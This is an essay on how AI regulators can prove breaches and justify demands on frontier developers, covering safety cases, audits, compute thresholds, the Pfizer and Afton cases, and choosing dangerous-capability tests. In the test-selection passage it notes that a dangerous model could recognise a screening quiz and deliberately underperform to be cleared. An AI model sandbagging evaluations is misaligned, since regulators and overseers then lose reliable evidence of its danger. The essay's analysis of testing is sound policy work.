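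A duty to justify suits an authority that knows less than the firm. Schuett and colleagues based their proposals partly on the assumption that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. The duty also deals with excuses. Gianmarco Gori told Soares that under the EU's product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. When the product is an AI agent, he asked whether it is enough for the company to say that it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. A duty to justify makes the company explain what it did.

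If nobody can measure a risk, even an honest developer can't prove that it is small. Requiring that proof would in effect ban the activity, but an authority that accepts any plausible explanation is no longer enforcing the duty. Guidance can also become compulsory in practice if firms are afraid to depart from it.

A sensible compromise is to make the firm justify only what it can know. It can say which safeguards it considered, what it tested, what each option would have cost and why it rejected any of them. If it never considered an obvious safeguard, the authority should find the firm in breach, which doesn't require estimating the probability of harm.

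### Safety cases

Such a justification can take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft have used safety cases for decades. The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can check.

For a hacking test, the broad claim might be that the model can't harm outsiders. Narrower claims might be that the test machines have no route to the internet, that engineers tried to find one and failed, and that an alarm stops the test if the model gets out. An inspector who finds an open internet connection has refuted the first narrower claim, and much of the argument with it, without estimating how likely the model was to use the connection. Anthropic's misconfigured tests in 2026 would have failed this check.

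In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training, which would apply the method before release, when the AI Act's coverage is least certain. Their value as proof would depend on who reads the argument and whether they can check the evidence.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who reviewed the accident for the government, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people who wrote the BAE Systems safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, treated the work as a paperwork exercise, and left many hazards unresolved.

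Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for dangers instead of assuming safety, and to make them short enough for people to use. Even a bad safety case is useful evidence for an authority, because it records what the firm claimed to know. The firm will find it hard to explain away an unresolved hazard in its own file.

### Outside audits

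The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which approved the work without checking it properly. Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm that chooses and pays its own auditor gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, so the regulator must watch both. Ayobami suggests requiring developers to use government-accredited auditors. Massachusetts did something similar for chemical plans, which only a state-authorised planner could certify. Accreditation helps, but it doesn't remove the incentive to please a client. An authority could also choose the auditor and bill the firm.

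An audit is more useful as proof when it certifies facts, such as that a developer ran a test on a certain date, that a filter was on, or that employees couldn't copy the model's parameters without approval. Two competent auditors should agree on these. If an auditor certifies that the remaining risk is "acceptable", the authority has only added another opinion to the dispute.

### Crossing a fixed line

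Drink-driving law is an example of a fixed limit. In 1967, Britain introduced a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Since then, a prosecutor has needed a blood, breath or urine test, but has not had to show that the driver was swerving or that alcohol affected that driver.

Legislators could choose a sensible drink-driving limit because researchers had compared the blood alcohol of thousands of drivers who had accidents with that of drivers who hadn't. Legislators needed good measurements of the risk to set the limit, but prosecutors don't need them to prove each breach. No such study supports the compute thresholds in frontier AI law. A developer that crosses one takes on duties, such as notifying the Commission, and breaks the law only if it neglects them. Under American law, chemical plants similarly take on safety-planning duties when they hold more than a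 specified amount of a listed substance.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advises governments to make it possible to replace the measure as well as adjust the number. Ayobami would add a range below the main threshold, from 10^24 to 10^26 operations, in which regulators could decide case by case whether a model needs the full set of safeguards. That would catch some dangerous models that need little computing power, but it brings back the judgement that a fixed threshold is meant to avoid.

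A fixed limit can also be set on the wrong thing. In the late 1990s Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat, repeatedly failed the USDA's limit for salmonella. The department tried to withdraw its inspectors, without whom the plant couldn't legally operate. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled for the company, because the tests partly measured bacteria that were already on the meat when it arrived. A failed test, however precise, therefore didn't show that the plant had done anything wrong.

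A regulator can prove a breach without measuring the risk if the rule governs conduct. For example, a rule could ban running hacking tests on any machine with an internet connection. The developer controls whether the machine is connected, and an inspector can check this in an afternoon. But some useful tests might need a connection, so the rule would need an exception, and developers would then argue about what the exception covers.

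### Disobeying an order

An authority that has already told a firm exactly what to do has to prove only that the firm didn't do it. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to stop misrepresenting its privacy settings and to run a programme for protecting users' data. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had disobeyed the order. The agency didn't have to put a price on lost privacy. The order left open how good the programme had to be, and because the parties settled, no court decided whether Facebook's was good enough. As *LabMD* shows, an order as vague as the law does little to make a breach easier to prove.

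An authority must know what to require before it can write a clear order. The DSA addresses this by making the firm write the first draft. According to the European Commission, Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit an action plan. A board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide and set a timetable. If Temu doesn't comply, it may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. A company that takes in €100 million a day could owe up to €5 million a day.

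A firm that drafts its own plan will be tempted to promise little, just as a developer is when it writes a safety framework. Here, however, the Commission decides whether the plan is sufficient.

Delay is harder to fix. On that timetable, Temu would have a binding plan about two years after the Commission opened its case. A frontier developer could replace its model several times in two years, so an order that named one model would often arrive too late. An order about how the developer tests all its models would stay useful for longer. Neither kind of order punishes the developer's earlier conduct, which is a serious gap if the main concern is the first accident.

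### One developer, six tests

Suppose a fictional developer, Ostrel, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in Europe and California. Nobody knows how likely the model is to help someone start an epidemic.

Ostrel promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test each new model's knowledge of dangerous biology before release. The laboratory's report arrives nine days after release. Ostrel's own risk assessment repeats last year's analysis, although the new model can plan experiments and order materials online, which the old one could not. Three of Ostrel's four main competitors use a second filter for biology questions. The filter would cost Ostrel €200,000 a year, and Ostrel recorded only that it is "not considered necessary". Ostrel also took five weeks to notify the Commission that its model would exceed the compute threshold, although the deadline was two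 weeks. No authority has issued an order to Ostrel.

Suppose instead that Ostrel has better lawyers. It notifies the Commission on time, analyses the new abilities at length, and promises outside tests only "where practicable". It still doesn't have the second filter, but it writes 40 pages arguing that it doesn't need it.

| What the authority tries to prove | Ostrel | Ostrel with better lawyers |
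|---|---|---|
| No adequate assessment | Strong case: nothing on the new abilities | Weak case: the analysis is thorough, if optimistic |
| Broke its own plan | Strong case: the outside tests came too late | No case: the promise is too loose |
| Did less than comparable firms | Good evidence: three of four competitors use the filter | The same evidence |
| Can't justify its choice | Strong case, if the law requires a justification | Depends on whether the reasons are true |
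| Crossed a fixed line and ignored the duty that followed | Certain: the notification was three weeks late | No case |
| Disobeyed an order | No case yet | No case yet |

The authority can easily penalise the first Ostrel, and the case it is most likely to win is about a late letter. None of the three cases based on documents and deadlines would succeed against the second Ostrel, although its model is just as dangerous.

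The authority still has the competitors' filters and the 40 pages. Suppose Ostrel mainly argues that the filter would block legitimate toxicologists. The authority can put 1,000 ordinary toxicology questions through a competitor's filter. If the filter blocks 300, Ostrel may have a good reason. If it blocks four, Ostrel has lost its main argument, and the authority can order it to install a comparable filter within 30 days. On day 31 an inspector can check whether the filter is there. If it is, Ostrel has obeyed the order, and to punish Ostrel for the months without a filter, the authority would have to rely on the competitors' practice and the failed justification.

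## How can a regulator show that its own demands are proportionate?

Ostrel could challenge the order to install a second filter by arguing that nobody knows how much the filter lowers the chance of an epidemic, so the authority can't show that the order is worth its cost. A firm can use the same missing figure to contest both its own duty and the regulator's demand.

### Suitable, necessary and balanced

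Under proportionality review, the authority's order must be suitable, necessary and not excessive. If several options are suitable, the necessity test requires the authority to choose the least onerous one. In Ostrel's case, a filter that stops no dangerous questions would be unsuitable. Withdrawing the model would be unnecessary if a filter worked just as well. A filter that stopped every dangerous question but also shut out most toxicologists might pass the first two tests and fail the third.

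If courts applied these tests strictly, most demands on frontier developers would fail, because each test requires comparing effects that nobody can measure well. Courts avoid this by reviewing technical judgements lightly. In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the European Court of Justice said that in complex technical areas it would overturn the legislature's choice only if that choice was "manifestly inappropriate", and that judges can't replace the legislature's view of the science with their own.

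Regulators get a similar margin for their conclusions, but courts review their procedure more strictly. Mougán and colleagues cite *Technische Universität München* (1991), in which the same court accepted that the European Commission needs a power of appraisal when a procedure involves complex technical evaluations. The Commission had refused to let a university import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free because it believed a European firm made an equivalent. The court still struck down the refusal, because the Commission had not shown that its advisers had the right expertise, had not heard the university and had not explained its decision properly.

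Judges also disagree about how light the review should be. In *Weiss* (2018), another case that Mougán and colleagues cite, the European Court of Justice accepted the European Central Bank's reasons for buying government bonds. Germany's constitutional court refused to follow the ruling in 2020, partly because it couldn't see how the bank had weighed the economic side effects. The bank then supplied documents on its deliberations, and the German parliament accepted them as sufficient.

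### Pfizer: more than conjecture, less than proof

In December 1998 the EU's Council of ministers banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, which would stop related drugs from working in human medicine. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

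The company had a good argument, as Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle*. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the drug. The committee also said that a full risk assessment was impossible without figures for how much resistance passed from livestock to people.

Pfizer argued that the authorities had to show harm was probable. It accused them of demanding proof of zero risk, which nobody can give for any chemical, and warned that this would soon paralyse innovation. The Council agreed that zero risk was the wrong test. But it thought that once new evidence pointed to a danger, it could require the producer to show that the product was still safe.

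In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) set a standard between these positions. An authority doesn't need conclusive proof that a risk is real or of how serious the harm would be, but it can't act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning one based on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. The data available when it acts must adequately support the existence of the risk.

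The court upheld the ban after examining the Council's record. The Council had to show that it had obtained as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, from experts who met standards of excellence, independence and transparency. It could reject its committee's conclusion only for reasons of at least the same scientific level. According to Segnana, the court found that the Council had relied mainly on parts of the committee's own analysis, and it cited three studies that supported a link between the additive and resistance in humans. Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) reprints the court's press release, which adds that bodies such as the World Health Organization had recommended ending the practice.

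The record was weak on a new study of live rats, which Denmark submitted after the committee gave its opinion. The committee replied only that the study contained nothing new. The court held that this reply was not a scientific opinion, and that a committee of government representatives was not independent enough to provide one. It excused the missing opinion because the Council already knew enough to interpret the study. A regulator would be unwise to rely on similar leniency, since the court said only exceptional circumstances justify it.

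Academic lawyers have found the standard awkward. Van Asselt and Vos (2005), in *The precautionary principle in times of intermingled uncertainty and risk*, used *Pfizer* to illustrate an "uncertainty paradox" in which authorities invoke precaution because the science is inconclusive, then look to science for evidence that would justify acting. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, a study of EU legislation and judgments, found no clear definition of how much uncertainty, and how serious a hazard, justifies precaution. They thought courts were more consistent than legislators because courts tended to require plausible evidence of a hazard.

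An AI-assisted epidemic has never happened, but the risk could still be more than hypothetical in the *Pfizer* sense, because the court did not require the Council to wait for patients to fall ill. A demand based only on a general fear of AI and pandemics would be close to conjecture. An authority would have a much better case if it had tested the model in question and found that the model could correct a beginner's mistakes in the laboratory.

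### Afton: a limit set before anyone had a test

*Afton* is closer to the problem of frontier AI, because the EU legislated before anyone had an adequate method for measuring the risk. The case concerned MMT, a manganese-based additive that raises the octane level of petrol. In 2009 the EU limited it to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. The same law required the Commission to develop a test method and report by the end of 2012, after which the limits could change.

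There was less scientific evidence than in *Pfizer*. No public or independent body had assessed MMT's effects on health. Industry studies reached widely different conclusions, depending on whether car makers or MMT producers had carried them out. In its impact assessment, the Commission had proposed neither a ban nor a numerical limit. A committee of the European Parliament had recommended a complete ban, without stating a scientific basis in its draft report.

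The European Court of Justice still required the institutions to show that they had actually exercised their discretion and considered all the relevant factors. They cited a 2008 Canadian industry study, 2004 research on health and emissions controls, a 2006 declaration on toxic metals, and a parliamentary workshop on MMT where Afton, a producer, had spoken. The court found this sufficient. Afton had asked the institutions for the science behind the limits and received documents that contained none, but the court replied that the studies were publicly available. This seems generous to the institutions, since a firm can hardly rebut a study without knowing that they are relying on it.

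Afton also complained that the figures of 6 and 2 milligrams had no scientific basis. The court answered that when the harm is uncertain, nobody can have more precise information about which limit would prevent it. Poor measurement of the risk therefore helped the legislature defend its figures.

This was easier to accept because the limits were temporary, applied to every producer and importer, and depended on the results of future tests. Afton's EU sales in 2008 were also less than 0.5% of worldwide MMT sales. A permanent limit aimed at one company's main product would have been harder to defend on the same evidence.

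An AI regulator can't rely on all of this leniency. *Afton* and *Pfizer* both concerned general legislation, whereas a Commission decision on one developer's model would need reasons specific to that model. Neither case concerned punishment, and doubt that can justify a precaution doesn't prove that a developer has already broken the law.

### A method for choosing tests

The AI Office began with requests for information, which are fairly easy to justify. Requiring a developer to run an expensive test of its model is more intrusive, and Mougán and colleagues propose a way to decide when this is proportionate. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office and two more at the European Commission's research centre. The Commission notes in *New paper in Science* (2026) that the authors' paper doesn't represent or commit the Office. Another author is the chief executive of Irregular, an AI security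 company, and declares a financial interest in it.

The method follows the three legal tests. For suitability, the criterion is how much information a test of a model provides about the particular risk, which is called the test's informational value. A test should be realistic, specific to the risk, scientifically rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect changes in a model's performance. A quiz that every new model passes is not sensitive enough. These properties are all matters of degree, so the regulator has to judge case by case how much of each is enough.

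To judge whether a test is necessary, the regulator compares it with other tests. The test is necessary if no other test provides at least as much information at a lower burden. The burden includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to develop and run the test, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model or a delay to its release.

To judge balance, the regulator weighs what a test would reveal against the burden it places on the developer. It considers how dangerous the model may be, how much confidence there is in that estimate, and how large the developer is. If there is no earlier estimate, the regulator can start from signs such as the training data or the expected number of users. It also considers how far the developer caused its own constraints. For example, a developer that scheduled a release for next Monday would have weak grounds to complain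 that a two-week test is too slow.

Mougán and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are worrying or inconclusive. They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software:

- HonestCyberEval directs the model to code that contains a planted flaw. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in practice, but passing is only weak evidence of danger.
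- BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work, and takes more effort to set up.
- CyberGym covers more flaws of more kinds, and appears to cost the most.

They consider all three tests necessary because each can provide a level of information that the other two can't match for the same burden. But they base this conclusion on descriptions of the tests, and don't score the tests' informational value or quantify their burden.

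### Three invented tests for one risk

Suppose a regulator wants to know which models could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Out of every 100 models, 10 could and 90 could not. Three tests are available, with invented figures:

| Test | Cost per model | Dangerous models flagged, out of 10 | Harmless models flagged, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written quiz | €20,000 | 10 | 40 |
| Planning exercise marked by experts | €300,000 | 9 | 9 |
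| Laboratory trial with beginners | €3 million | 9 | 9 |

All three tests are suitable, because each usefully separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The laboratory trial is unnecessary, because the planning exercise is equally informative at a tenth of the cost. The quiz and the exercise both remain candidates, because the quiz is cheaper and the exercise produces fewer errors overall.

Giving every model the planning exercise would cost €30 million. The regulator could instead give all 100 models the quiz, for €2 million, and require the exercise only for the 50 that the quiz flags, for another €15 million, or €17 million in total. If the exercise has the same error rates among those 50, it flags nine dangerous models and four harmless ones. Testing in two stages then costs €13 million less, misses no additional dangerous models and raises five fewer false alarms.

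This result depends on the quiz catching every dangerous model. If a dangerous model recognises the quiz as a test and deliberately does badly, the regulator will clear it at the first stage without testing it further.

### Measuring the value of a measurement

The table also depends on knowing how often each test is right. To find out, researchers would need models they already knew were dangerous. Even if they had 10 and a test caught nine, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats risk as objective but any measurement of it as "inter-subjective at best". On that view, a regulator can hope for no more than agreement among assessors.

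Small errors in these rates can change the answer. Suppose the planning exercise actually catches only seven of the 10 dangerous models, while the laboratory trial catches all 10. The trial is then necessary to reach that level of accuracy. Using it at the second stage would cost €150 million instead of €15 million and catch three more dangerous models, at €45 million each. That is worth paying if a missed model would cause €1 billion of harm on average, but not if it would cause €10 million, and the regulator doesn't know the average harm.

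Mougán and colleagues acknowledge that weighing information against burden is an open challenge, and that choosing a test ultimately requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". They also want more research on the minimum informational value and on when two tests are equally effective.

If researchers have published only one test for a risk, that test counts as necessary because there is nothing to compare it with. A developer may have a less burdensome test of its own, but the regulator can't consider one it doesn't know about. Mougán and colleagues ask researchers to document the effectiveness and burden of their tests, which would help. A regulator could also invite the developer to propose a less burdensome test and show that it is as informative. A developer that proposed nothing would find it harder to argue in court later that an easier option existed.

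The method is probably more useful for building a record than for calculating an answer. After *Pfizer* and *Afton*, an authority has to show what evidence it considered and why it acted on that evidence. A short document that lists the available tests, their known weaknesses and the reasons for rejecting the cheaper ones would largely meet this requirement, even without a single reliable score. But the document would justify only the test. If the results are bad and the regulator wants to order a filter, it has to show separately that the filter is suitable, necessary and balanced.

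### Acting while in doubt

Some people think regulators should wait for better evidence. Mondaq's *And You Thought Tariff Based Trade Barriers Were a Curse* treats the virginiamycin ban as an example of officials following public opinion instead of science. Acting too early does harm. A test that measures the wrong thing takes up time that safety staff could use better, and it may reassure people about a dangerous model. A firm that sues may also win too late for it to matter. The ban on Pfizer's virginiamycin stayed in force for the nearly four years until judgment, and a frontier model would be obsolete by then.

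The opposing view has support in international environmental policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in *The precautionary principle* (2019), rejects "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The European Environment Agency considers precaution particularly relevant to emerging technologies, where much more is unknown than known, and discusses using different strengths of evidence for different purposes. On this view, a regulator could require a €20,000 quiz on the basis of a plausible concern, but would need much more evidence to withdraw a model.

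The second position seems better for demands that are cheap to meet, reversible and likely to produce evidence. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if someone will produce it, and a developer may be the only one able to test an unreleased model. Testing is also the easiest way to get more evidence, so a developer that opposes a test because there is too little evidence to justify it would prolong the shortage.

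Cheap demands can add up. Fifty requests at €100,000 each cost €5 million, although each might pass a proportionality test by itself. Some cheap demands also have effects that are hard to reverse. Giving outside testers a copy of a model's weights costs little, but if someone steals the copy, nobody can get it back. Letting them test the model on the developer's own computers would be safer and often just as informative.

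Temporary measures can also last. The Council called its 1998 ban an interim measure that it could reconsider, but the EU banned all antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. Later evidence may have justified that. The MMT law was stricter about revision, allowing the limit to rise only if a risk assessment justified it. The producer therefore stays restricted for as long as the risk is poorly understood. For frontier models, a regulator could instead let each testing requirement expire after a year unless it publishes what the results have shown. This would also give the regulator a reason to find out whether the test works.
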